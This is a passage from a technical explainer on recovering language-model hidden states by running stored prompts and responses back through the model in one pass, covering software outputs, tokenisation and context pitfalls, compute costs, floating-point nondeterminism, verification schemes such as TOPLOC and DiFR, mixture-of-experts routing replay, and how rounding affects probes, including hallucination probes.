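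The contrast is less clear in a smaller test that removed only 16 directions. Removing either set did about equal damage on most of the multiple-choice tasks. On CommonsenseQA, removing response directions lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 36.4%, and removing prompt directions lowered it to 36.0%. The contrast remained on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that the model answers in its own words. There, removing response directions lowered accuracy from 19.6% to 3.6%, but removing prompt directions lowered it only to 19.1%. Oddly, removing 16 prompt directions did harm when removing 48 did none. The accuracies before any removal also differ between the two tests, so other settings may have changed.

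Shao and colleagues also found that capturing 95% of the variance took 2,961 directions for states from all decode steps, 644 for states from one fixed decode step, and 456 for prompt states. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the amount of data. Eight tasks with 128 prompts each give only 1,024 states if each prompt contributes one, while a similar run over all decode steps collected 18,560.

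In these experiments, the model processed prompt tokens in parallel and response tokens one at a time, so the results alone can't separate the effect of the kind of token from the effect of how it was processed. The equivalence proof shows that, for an ordinary causal transformer, the state at a given position is the same whether the model computes it in a decode step or in a parallel pass. The findings of Shao and colleagues therefore concern which tokens the states come from. The state at the last prompt token can't stand in for the response states, but a forced run over the response recovers them.

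### What the software returns

Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running language models, can return hidden states from both its generation function and an ordinary forward pass, but arranges them differently in each case. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the generation function returns the decoder's states as a nested list, with one entry per generated token, each containing one array per layer. Hugging Face also documents a newer output format for decoder-only models, with fields for the generated IDs, processed scores, raw logits, attention weights and KV cache.

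With the five-token prompt and three-token response above, the list has three entries. The first covers positions 0 to 4, because prefill produced the first response token. The second covers position 5, the third covers position 6, and no entry covers position 7.

According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a forward pass returns one array for the embeddings and one for each layer, each covering the whole sequence. An 80-layer model therefore returns 81 arrays. Array 0 holds the embeddings, and array 20 holds the output of the twentieth layer.

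A forward pass and a generation call arrange hidden states differently, and the two arrangements are easy to confuse. In the forum thread *The hidden_states when i use model.generate*, a user wanted the last layer's states for the prompt and the response. The suggested code runs a forward pass over the prompt, generates a response, and joins the last item of each result. This can't work, because the last item is the last layer in the forward pass but the last generated token, at every layer, in the generation output. A forward pass over the prompt and the finished response would have given the user the last layer's states for both in one array.

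Inference servers are built for speed and usually discard hidden states. vLLM, a popular open-source server, has been able to save them since version 0.18. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, by Schmitt-Ulms, explains how the feature reuses a mechanism from speculative decoding. Some drafting methods need the main model's hidden states, so vLLM already had a way to pass them to a draft model. The feature passes them to a dummy draft model, which does no computation and places them in its own cache. Another component then writes the cache to disk.

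This version saves states only for the prompt, and Schmitt-Ulms recommends asking for a single new token. This still works for forced decoding, because the researcher can submit the original prompt and the stored response together as one long prompt and discard the new token. Each request produces a file containing the states and the token IDs, so the researcher can easily check that the server processed the right tokens. vLLM has since added a per-request option, `include_output_tokens`, which is off by default.

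vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* adds two warnings. Chunked prefill, in which the server processes a long prompt in pieces, is incompatible with the feature and has to be off. The last layer's states also come without the final normalisation. Transformers applies that normalisation to the last array it returns for many models, including Llama, so a probe trained on last-layer states from one program may fail on states from the other. Schmitt-Ulms mentions small mismatches between the two programs more generally as a source of bugs.

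Other servers let the user choose which hidden states to return. Modular's *ReturnHiddenStates* has settings for none, the last token's, or every token's. Forced decoding normally needs every token's states, but the last token's are enough for a probe that uses only the end of a response.

Prefix caching can also leave some hidden states missing. Many servers keep the keys and values of prompts they have already processed, so when a new request shares its opening with an earlier one, they skip that part and don't recompute its hidden states. LMCache's *Hidden states* warns that later stages then receive truncated or wrong activations for that part, and offers a separate store for hidden states. If many of the responses share a long prompt, it is worth checking that the output has one row of hidden states per token.

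### The same tokens

Using the saved token IDs avoids the mismatches that can arise when a researcher tokenises the text again. Suppose a vocabulary contains the tokens "believ", "able" and "believable". The tokeniser turns the finished word into the single token "believable", but the model, which chooses one token at a time, may have written "believ" and then "able". The text is identical, but the original run had two states for the word and the forced run has one. Every later token also has a different context and sits one position earlier, so labels attached to token numbers point to the wrong tokens.

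How often this happens depends on the tokeniser, the sampling settings and the kind of text. A researcher who has the original token IDs for some of the responses can measure the rate by converting the IDs to text and back and counting the differences. Even a low rate affects many long responses. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, of thousand-token responses would contain at least one difference. The states before the first difference would still be right, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting them.

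Errors often occur where the prompt and response are joined. If the researcher joins them as text and then tokenises the result, the last character of the prompt may merge with the first characters of the response into a token that neither contained. Tokenising them separately and joining the IDs is safer, though some tokenisers add a space at the start of any text they receive, including the response. A length limit can also cut off a response partway through a character that takes several tokens, such as an emoji. Converting the response to text then replaces the fragment with a placeholder symbol, which has different token IDs.

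Cleaning the text before tokenising it does more damage. In the forum thread *Disparity between output from `forward` and `generate` for greedy search (using Whisper)*, a user ran a greedy check on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Whisper's transcript of a recording began "Mr. Quilter is the apostle of the middle classes". The user's script normalised the transcript, tokenised it again, added the special tokens by hand and took the most probable next token at every position. The result began "Mrister Quter is theive apostle of thethe middle classes".

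The normalisation is a likelier cause than the forward pass, which a reply in the thread blamed. It removes capitals and punctuation and writes "mister" for "Mr.", so the script had forced a text that Whisper never generated. "Mrister" looks like a mixture of the two spellings. The check worked as intended, since it showed that the input was wrong. The reply argued that only the forward pass's prediction at the last position is usable, but Whisper's decoder uses a causal mask, so the predictions at earlier positions are usable too.

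### The same context

An error in the prompt is worse than one late in the response, because it affects every response state.

A chat template wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking, and adds a marker at the end that opens the model's turn. If the researcher leaves the template out, the model processes the conversation as an ordinary document. Applying the template can also duplicate the token that marks the start of a sequence, because many templates already include it and the tokeniser may add another. Some templates insert a default system prompt when the user hasn't supplied one, and some insert the current date, so running the same script a month later gives different tokens. Templates also change between versions of a model.

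The system prompt is often missing from saved conversations, because the company running the chat service writes it and the user never sees it. It can be thousands of tokens long, and every response token can attend to it.

Reasoning models raise a similar problem, because many services hide the reasoning, replace it with a summary or delete it from the log. The reasoning was in the context when the model wrote the answer, so a forced run over only the question and the visible answer recovers the states the model would have had if it had written that answer without reasoning first. Adding the summary doesn't fix this, because its tokens differ from those of the original reasoning.

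In a conversation with several turns, the researcher may also have to leave reasoning out. Many chat systems delete the reasoning from earlier turns before the model starts a new one. The model then writes its first answer with the first question and first reasoning in context, but its second answer with the first question and answer, the second question and only the second reasoning. No single sequence matches both contexts, so recovering the hidden states for both answers takes two forced runs. The first answer appears in both runs, but only the run that includes the first reasoning recovers its original states.

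The context must also include any tool outputs. If a model searched the web halfway through a response, its later tokens depend on the search results. The researcher needs a saved copy of those results because repeating the search may return different pages. The model processed these tokens but didn't write them, so the researcher should keep them in the input but usually exclude them when averaging hidden states over the response.

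If a conversation exceeded the model's context limit, the software may have dropped the oldest messages, and the forced run has to drop the same ones. The forced run can also cut text that the original run kept, if its tokeniser has a lower length limit than the server had. Truncation during generation is harder to reproduce. Some software deletes the oldest entries from the KV cache to make room for new tokens, but keeps the later keys and values, which the model computed while the deleted tokens were still there. The forced run has to repeat these deletions at the same points.

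To process many responses together, software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until they match the longest. Padding on the right can't affect the states of real tokens, because the causal mask blocks it, but its own states can be collected by mistake. If a three-token response has two padding tokens after it, the last three rows hold one real state and two padding states. Padding on the left comes before the real tokens, where the causal mask doesn't block it, so the software has to mask it explicitly.

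Left padding can also shift the position numbers. Most current models use rotary position encoding, in which the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on the distance $i-j$. Shifting every position by the same amount leaves these distances unchanged, so the states stay the same apart from rounding. GPT-2 uses a separate learned vector for each position number, so a shift changes every state. The simplest fix is to number the first real token 0, as in the original run.

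### The same model

The name of a model doesn't always identify its weights. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, and a research group may keep several checkpoints from one training run. An adapter adds a further difference. The common kind leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two small trained matrices, so that the model computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

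If the original model used adapters, loading only the base model changes what every adapted layer computes. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory, must also match. If the server used a 4-bit version, the 16-bit original has different weights from the model that wrote the response. Dropout should be off in the forced run, as it normally is during generation.

A steering vector is another change to the computation that the text doesn't record. It is a vector that software adds to the hidden state at some layer to influence what the model writes:

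$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

If the original run added a vector $v$ to the hidden states, the forced run must add the same vector, with the same strength $\alpha$, at the same layer and positions. The researcher also has to decide whether to record the state before or after the addition, since the two differ by $\alpha v$.

The forced run has to edit the same positions as the original run. In the Llama 2 test with 48 directions, Shao and colleagues found that removing the response directions during decoding lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, while removing them only during prefill changed it by 0.7 points on average. If a response was generated with directions removed during decoding, the forced run has to remove them only at the response positions and leave the prompt alone.

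Steering code can fail without warning in a forced run. To restrict an edit to generated tokens, Shao and colleagues applied it only when the model processed a single token at a time. Code with that condition never makes the edit there, because a forced run processes hundreds of tokens in one call. The researcher would then get an unsteered model's states on steered text. Selecting the positions by number avoids this. In the earlier example, the edit applies at positions 5 and 6 but not at position 4, because prefill produced that state in the original run.

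### What it costs

A forced run does almost the same arithmetic as the original generation but finishes much sooner. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses such computations in terms of work, which is the total number of operations, and depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Depth sets a lower limit on the running time, however many processors are available.

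For each token, a model with $N$ parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a sequence of $n$ tokens takes about

$$2Nn$$

operations. Attention adds a part that grows with the square of the length. These counts are the same for a forced run and for generation with a cache, except that generation skips the last token. The depth is very different. To write 1,000 tokens, a 32-layer model has to go through about 32,000 layers one after another, since each token depends on the one before. A forced run goes through 32.

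A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations and read roughly $3\times10^{12}$ bytes per second. In a decode step, it has to read all 16 GB to process one token, which takes about 5.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time reading the model from memory. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take 5.3 seconds.

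A forced run reads the weights once and uses them for all 1,000 tokens. The arithmetic takes 16 milliseconds and the reading 5.3, and the two can overlap, so in this ideal case the forced run is about 330 times as fast as generating the response. Real servers narrow the gap by generating many responses together. If the processor generates 100 responses at a time, each reading of the weights serves 100 tokens, and the forced run is only about three times as fast. That figure leaves out the cache, which the processor has to read separately for each response.

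The same difference appears in reinforcement learning training, where one model writes responses and a second model scores them. Besta and colleagues say that sequential decoding takes most of the running time. The scoring model usually needs only a single forward pass over each finished response, which they say takes considerably less computation.

A forced run can also use less computation than generation, which has to run every layer to choose each token. The state at layer 20 depends only on the layers below it, so a researcher who needs nothing higher can stop an 80-layer model there and save three quarters of the computation. Stopping early rules out the log-probability check, but the researcher can run the check on a sample of responses first. Skipping the token scores also saves memory, since the scores for 1,000 positions take 512 MB with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes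 per score.

Hidden states take up far more space than the text they come from. Schmitt-Ulms gives the example of Qwen3-8B, where the states of four layers for about 8,000 tokens come to 268 MB. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the states of one token at all layers, in 16-bit numbers, need

$$80\times 8{,}192\times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720\ \text{bytes}$$

or 1.31 MB. The table shows what this means for an archive of 500,000 tokens.

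| What to keep | Per token | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| States at all 80 layers | 1.31 MB | 655 GB |
| States at four layers | 65.5 KB | 32.8 GB |
| States at one layer | 16.4 KB | 8.2 GB |
| Token IDs | 4 bytes | 2 MB |

Storing the token IDs and recomputing the states takes about 330,000 times less space than storing the states at every layer, and it need not take longer than reading them from disk. A model of this size has about 70 billion parameters, so processing 500,000 tokens takes about $7\times10^{16}$ operations. Processors with a combined peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second would need about three minutes at 40% of that speed. Reading the 655 GB of stored states from a disk at 3 GB per second would take more than three and a half minutes.

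## How close are the recovered numbers to the original ones?

Even with the same tokens, weights and settings, a forced run rarely returns exactly the same hidden states as the original run, because the two runs add the same numbers in different orders and the hardware rounds the intermediate results. In the 16-bit arithmetic that servers commonly use, the states probably differ by about 1%. The difference stays small in a dense model, where every token passes through all the weights, but it can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

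### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has a mantissa, which holds its leading digits, and an exponent, which sets its scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines, uses a decimal example to show how addition can lose digits. If the mantissa holds three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4.

Language models mostly run in one of three number formats. The 32-bit format, fp32, has 23 bits of mantissa, while the 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, have ten and seven. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a bf16 result, using the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next bf16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding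 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In fp32, both orders give the same result.

Each layer of a model adds thousands of products to compute each entry of a hidden state, so even a small change in the order of addition can alter many entries.

### Why a forced run adds in a different order

In a test by Thinking Machines, repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor gave identical results every time. But multiplying the first row of a 2,048-row matrix on its own gave a different answer for that row than multiplying the full matrix did. Thinking Machines argues that the common explanation for such differences, that the processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order, doesn't apply when a language model runs.

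A kernel, the program that carries out one operation on the processor, divides up a sum differently depending on how many rows it has to process. Such a kernel lacks what Thinking Machines calls batch invariance, the property that the result for one row doesn't depend on how many others are processed with it. The number of rows on a shared server depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same request can give slightly different numbers from one minute to the next.

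Forced decoding changes the number of rows even on an idle machine, because it processes the whole sequence at once. With a single row, as in a decode step for one response, the fastest matrix kernels usually don't use the processor's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply blocks of numbers.

The attention computation also changes. A decode step processes only one new token, which is too little work to occupy every core, so the kernel often splits the cached keys and values between cores and combines their partial sums. A sum over 1,000 cached entries might become four sums over 250 entries each. A forced run has enough tokens to keep the cores busy without splitting any sum.

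The position of the cache boundary can also affect the recovered numbers. Suppose a kernel adds entries in blocks of 32, and there are 80 cached entries and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs five blocks, instead of the four it would need for all 128 entries together.

Batch-invariant kernels avoid all this by adding numbers in the same order regardless of the amount of work, but they are slower. In Thinking Machines' test, an ordinary vLLM server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. With batch-invariant kernels it took 55 seconds, which an improvement to the attention kernel reduced to 42.

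Recovery can be exact if the original run and the forced run use matching batch-invariant arithmetic. Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, using one program to sample responses and another to recompute their log-probabilities in a forced run. When both programs used this arithmetic, the results were identical to the last bit. In a comparison run without it, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions (a measure of how much two distributions differ, with 0 meaning they are identical) stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. Exact recovery has to be planned in advance, because if the original server used ordinary kernels, a researcher would have to repeat its order of addition, which depended on whatever else the server was doing.

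### Why rounding can change a new response but not a stored one

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. The model then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

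Texts diverge this way when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues give an example where one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so the two runs chose different words, and every later token then had a different context.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the answers to over 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark diverged across these combinations in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. However, fp32 needs twice as much memory and time as bf16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory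 than full fp32.

Generating a greedy response again is an unreliable way to recover its hidden states. Even though greedy decoding involves no randomness, rounding can reverse the order of the top two tokens and so change the text. The same reversal can happen in a forced run, but the text stays the same because each next token comes from the saved response. Rounding errors can reach later positions only through the keys and values, and in a dense model small changes in these produce small changes in the states.

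Measurements by Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, show how different the two situations are. Khatri ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same inputs with different batch sizes and compared hidden states by relative distance:

$$r=\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

In bf16, at the 20th generated token, the distances in an early layer fell into two groups. The distance $r$ was typically around 0.003 when both runs were processing the same token. It was around 1 when the texts had diverged, meaning the difference was about as large as the state itself. Only 1.5% of cases fell between the groups. Rounding errors grew little with depth. At the last prompt token, they were typically 1.6 times as large in deeper layers as in the early one.

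### How closely one pass reproduces generation

The most direct measurements come from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a system for detecting whether a company that serves an open-weight model is secretly running a cheaper version to save money. The server saves a compact record of the last layer's hidden states while it generates. A checker then runs the prompt and the finished response through the model in a single pass and compares the resulting states with the record. Because the server generates token by token with a KV cache, this is exactly the comparison between generation and forced decoding.

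The main experiments use bf16 and compare exponents and mantissas separately. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the 2,048th generated token of each of 2,000 responses.

| Entries compared in each state | Matching exponents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 128 largest | 254,693 of 256,000 | 99.5% |
| 1,024 largest | 2,023,123 of 2,048,000 | 98.8% |
| 2,048 largest | 3,997,083 of 4,096,000 | 97.6% |
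| All 4,096 | 7,495,155 of 8,192,000 | 91.5% |

Over the whole state, 8.5% of exponents don't match, but numbers with different exponents can have close values, as 0.996 and 1 do in bf16. Of the mismatched exponents, 85% were off by only one. The exponents of about 16,000 entries, or 0.2%, were off by 100 or more. According to Ong and colleagues, this happens when two nearly equal numbers cancel, leaving exactly zero in one run and a tiny remainder in the other. The exponents are then far apart, but both values are close to zero. Most such cases were in the smaller half of the entries.

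Two values with the same exponent can still differ by up to a factor of two, so the mantissas matter as well. Across all the comparisons of processors and attention kernels, the worst record had an average mantissa difference of 6.3 steps among entries with matching exponents. One bf16 step is 0.4% to 0.8% of the value, so this is a difference of 2.5% to 5%.

The errors grew with position in the response because the hidden states of later tokens depend on more cached keys and values, each with its own error. Ong and colleagues describe the growth as moderate, so the hidden states of a long response shouldn't be much harder to recover than those of a short one.

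Using the same hardware to generate the text and recompute the states made little difference to the worst cases. In one test, three models generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts on one Nvidia A100, one 4090 or two 4090s, and the states were then recomputed on each of these setups. For each pairing of setups, the worst record had between 15 and 20 mismatched exponents among the 128 largest entries. The count was 16 when a single A100 did both, and 15 when two 4090s generated the text and an A100 recomputed the states.

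Changing the attention kernel gave a wider range, from 12 to 28 mismatches. When FlashAttention 2, a widely used kernel, generated the text, recomputing with the same kernel gave 28 mismatches, and recomputing with PyTorch's standard kernel gave 16. Each figure comes from one extreme record, so they don't show which kernel is closer on average.

An error in the prompt has a much larger effect. Ong and colleagues added a system prompt during generation and left it out of the recomputation. With a short instruction to praise tacos, every record had at least 67 mismatched exponents out of 128. An instruction to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty gave at least 74, and one to advertise a vitamin supplement at least 95. Recomputing with a different model gave at least 125. If a server saves these records, which take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, a researcher can later use them to confirm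 that a forced run had the right prompt.

### Does the forced run need the same precision?

In one TOPLOC experiment, every record failed when a server generated a response in bf16 and the checker recomputed it in fp32. The test measures whether the checker can detect a change of precision, and even a small change can be easy to detect, so the failures aren't necessarily a reason to avoid higher precision in a forced run.

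Ong and colleagues compared the formats by adding 16 zero bits to the end of each bf16 value. The result almost never equals a value computed in fp32, much as 0.33000000 doesn't equal 0.33333333. In the closest record, the mantissas differed by 27,892 fp32 steps on average, while the test allowed only 256. But one bf16 step is 65,536 fp32 steps, so the average difference was less than half a bf16 step and would be unlikely to affect a probe's output noticeably.

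The reverse test, in which the server generated in fp32 and the checker recomputed in bf16, is more informative because its figures are for the worst record rather than the best. That record had 14 mismatched exponents and an average mantissa difference of 4.4 bf16 steps. With bf16 on both sides, the figures were 16 and 6.3. Using different precisions therefore caused no more error than using bf16 alone.

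Khatri found much the same for Gemma 3 4B on a single type of processor. At the last prompt token, changing only the batch size in bf16 moved the states by a median of 0.49%, and switching from fp32 to bf16 moved them by 0.44%. On the other two models, changing the batch size caused about an eighth as much error in fp16 as in bf16, as expected from fp16's three extra bits of precision.

fp16 can't represent numbers above 65,504. Gemma's states exceeded that limit, and 80% of the arrays that Khatri stored for it in fp16 contained no usable numbers. A researcher who converts a bf16 model to fp16 for a forced run should check for overflow.

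### Telling rounding from a mistake

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, criticise TOPLOC for applying one fixed threshold to every model, which they found too coarse to detect changes such as quantisation. They compare fingerprints of the hidden states instead. The server multiplies each state $a$ by a random matrix $P$ with only a few rows and saves the result. The checker recomputes the state as $\hat a$ and measures

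$$d=\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert$$

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so $d$ estimates how far the whole state has moved. The threshold comes from known-correct runs on several kinds of hardware. With this method, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly, so quantisation moves the states clearly more than rounding does.

Their other method needs no saved states, only the sampler's random seed. Many servers sample by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

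$$t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+\tau g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. With the seed, the checker can reproduce the noise and work out which token it would have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens matched. This extends the greedy check to sampled responses if the archive includes the seed.

Over 95% of tokens often still matched when the server had a small misconfiguration, so a high match rate doesn't prove that the setup is right. To detect small misconfigurations, Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each stored token's score fell below the score of the checker's choice, then average this gap over many tokens, sometimes thousands.

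They also point out that in any check based on hidden states, a match shows that the states belong to the text, but not that the model wrote it. A company could write whatever text it liked, run the model over it and save the resulting states, and these would pass.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of separate feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. For an input $x$, the router computes one score per expert, $s=xW_r$, and keeps the $K$ highest. The layer's output is

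$$y=\sum_i g_i E_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{I_i\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j I_j\exp(s_j)}$$

where $E_i$ is the $i$-th expert and $I_i$ is 1 if the router chose it and 0 if not.

A small change in $x$ makes a small change in $g_i$ and $E_i(x)$, but it can flip $I_i$ from 0 to 1. If two experts are nearly tied for the last selected spot, a rounding error can replace one with the other. Fixing the text prevents such errors from changing the tokens, but not from changing which experts the model uses.

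Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the routers' choices differ when two programs run the same model on the same tokens. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, a server program, then passed the same tokens through the model in Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers' choices differed. For 94% of tokens, the choice differed in at least one layer, and the average was about six layers per token.

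The model's predictions changed much less than one might expect from these figures. The KL divergence between the two runs was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. A swap usually involves two experts that the router rates almost equally, and the other chosen experts stay the same. The harm was concentrated in a small fraction of tokens. Tokens whose probability changed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the dense model. Ma and colleagues used different programs for generating and recomputing, so using the same program for both might cause fewer swaps.

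In the DiFR experiments, Karvonen and colleagues also saw discrepancies when they ran this model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in Hugging Face's library instead of vLLM. The largest were about as big as those from storing the KV cache in 8 bits.

The remedy is to save the router's choices during generation and reuse them. In Ma and colleagues' method, called rollout routing replay, the second run takes $I_i$ from the record and computes everything else itself:

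$$g_i^{\text{replay}}=\frac{I_i^{\text{saved}}\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j I_j^{\text{saved}}\exp(s_j)}$$

When the experts are fixed, the rest of the calculation is smooth, so small errors stay small, as they do in a dense model. Replay cut the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, and made large discrepancies about ten times rarer.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that hidden states and router scores can still differ between runs under replay, because only the choice of experts comes from the record. *T1* (2026), which uses the method to train agents, says that "Replay is only as good as the record". Ma and colleagues store the expert choices with the KV cache, so the choices remain available when the server reuses a cached prompt.

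Replay matters most when each token uses only one expert, because a swap then replaces the expert layer's whole contribution. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model and calls replay the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping the model's reinforcement learning stable.

The record is fairly large. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that stores one 32-bit integer for each chosen expert at each layer, for every token except one. A model that chooses eight experts at each of 48 layers therefore needs about 1.5 KB per token. The missing token is presumably the last, which the model never processes during generation.

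Some mixture-of-experts models also limit how many tokens each expert can take at once. Karvonen and colleagues note that the experts a token gets can then depend on other people's requests in the same batch. In such a model, even perfect arithmetic wouldn't recover the original states from the text alone. Only saved routes show which experts the model used, and most archives of responses don't contain them.

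### What the difference does to a probe

For a linear probe, there is a simple limit on how much rounding can change the result. The probe's score is $z=\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h+b$. If the recovered state is $\mathbf h+\boldsymbol\delta$, the score changes by $\mathbf w^{\top}\boldsymbol\delta$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\Delta z|=|\mathbf w^{\top}\boldsymbol\delta|\le\lVert\mathbf w\rVert\,\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert$$

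The score changes by at most the length of the weight vector times the length of the difference between the original and recovered states. A verdict can therefore change only if the original score was within this bound of the threshold. The logistic function has a slope of at most a quarter, so the probability changes by at most a quarter of the bound.

Suppose a hidden state has length 100, the weight vector has length 0.5 and the recovered state is off by 1%. Then $\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert=1$, and the score can change by at most 0.5. If the probe gave a token a 90% probability of being hallucinated, its score is 2.2, so rounding couldn't bring it below a threshold of 50%. A token at 55% has a score of 0.2, so rounding could bring it below the threshold.

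The bound assumes that the error points in exactly the same direction as the probe's weights. If its direction were random, the typical change in a model with 4,096 entries per state would be about 64 times smaller ($\sqrt{4096}=64$), or 0.008. The actual change is probably somewhere in between, because Khatri found that rounding errors tend to be largest in the directions along which the states vary most, and a probe may well rely on those directions.

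Many probes also rescale each entry to have the same variance before applying the weights. To use the bound on the original states, the researcher first has to divide each weight by that entry's standard deviation. Entries that vary little, and any rounding errors in them, then get more weight. Most of the exponent mismatches in TOPLOC were in small entries, but this is less reassuring for these probes.

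Khatri measured how often a probe's verdict on the same input changed between two runs with different settings. The probes were linear classifiers and small neural networks. They rescaled their inputs and detected either positive film reviews or spam. In the table, "same text" means that the two runs matched on every generated token that Khatri checked.

| Change between the runs | Verdicts changed, last prompt token | Verdicts changed, 20th generated token, same text | Verdicts changed, 20th generated token, different text |
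|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | no such cases |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.018% | 0.040% | 15.8% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.143% | 0.283% | 13.2% |
| fp32 to bf16 | 0.117% | 0.235% | 12.9% |

At most about three verdicts in a thousand changed when the text was the same, compared with more than one in eight when it was different. Some of the same-text changes may come from undetected differences in the text, because Khatri checked only four of the generated tokens. Across all the generated tokens tested, including those with different text, verdicts changed about equally often in each direction, and AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

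Changing the batch size in bf16 changed 0.14% of the probes' classifications at the last prompt token but 2.1% of the model's next tokens. The model selects from about 100,000 tokens, and the top two often have similar probabilities, whereas a probe only has to distinguish two well-separated classes.

These experiments compared runs with different batch sizes and precisions, but every run generated text token by token. Ong and colleagues compared token-by-token generation with a single pass but trained no probes. Neither study compared a probe's scores on states saved during generation with its scores on states recovered from the same response, and no other published study seems to have done so. Such a comparison would probably give results similar to Khatri's same-text figures for dense models, because both kinds of difference come from the order in which numbers are added.

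The figures could be higher for harder tasks. Film reviews and spam are easy to classify, and Khatri expects more changes for safety probes, which must keep false alarms low and have smaller margins. A classifier that looks up the most similar stored states would also be more sensitive. In bf16, changing the batch size replaced a few per cent of each state's ten nearest neighbours. All three models were dense, so how swapped experts would affect a probe is unknown.

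Researchers working with archived text can largely avoid the problem by using forced runs to both train and test the probe, preferably with the same software and precision. The probe is then never applied to states from the original generation. Khatri similarly recommends that monitors of generated text run the finished text through the model again deterministically before applying the probe. The mismatch matters mainly when a probe trained on recovered states is applied to a response that the model is still writing.

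## What have probes on recovered states found?

When a prompt contains the facts that a response should follow, probes on hidden states usually detect hallucinations better than methods that use only the text. The states don't have to come from the model that wrote the response. But probes are much less reliable on tasks and kinds of error missing from their training data.

### Hallucinations in Llama 2's responses

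The 2023 study by CH-Wang and colleagues used Llama 2, which is now several generations old. For news summaries, the prompt was a CNN or Daily Mail article followed by "TL;DR:", which often introduces a summary in internet posts. For dialogue, the prompt contained a conversation, a sentence of background knowledge and two worked examples, and the model wrote the next turn. For restaurant descriptions, the prompt contained a list of attributes, such as a name and a price range, and nine or ten worked examples. The researchers chose the number of examples to get a mix of faithful and hallucinated responses. The model hallucinated in 28% of 4,684 summaries, 70% of 924 dialogue turns and 54% of 4,998 restaurant descriptions.

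The three annotators followed strict rules that differed between tasks. If a restaurant's listed price was more than £30, describing its prices as high counted as a hallucination. In dialogue, an opinion was acceptable next to a fact from the background sentence, but a reply that contained only an opinion counted as entirely hallucinated.

Besides the linear and attention-pooling probes, CH-Wang and colleagues trained an ensemble. Llama 2 13B has 40 layers with two steps each, which gives 80 separate probes. The ensemble combines their predictions:

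$$p_{\text{ens}}(y_i=1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{l,m}\beta_{l,m}\,p_{l,m}(y_i=1)\Big)$$

Here $p_{l,m}$ is the prediction of the probe at layer $l$, and $m$ is either the attention step or the feed-forward step. Training freezes the 80 probes, then fits the weights $\beta_{l,m}$. To classify a whole response, the researchers pooled the states of all its tokens and predicted whether it contained any hallucination.

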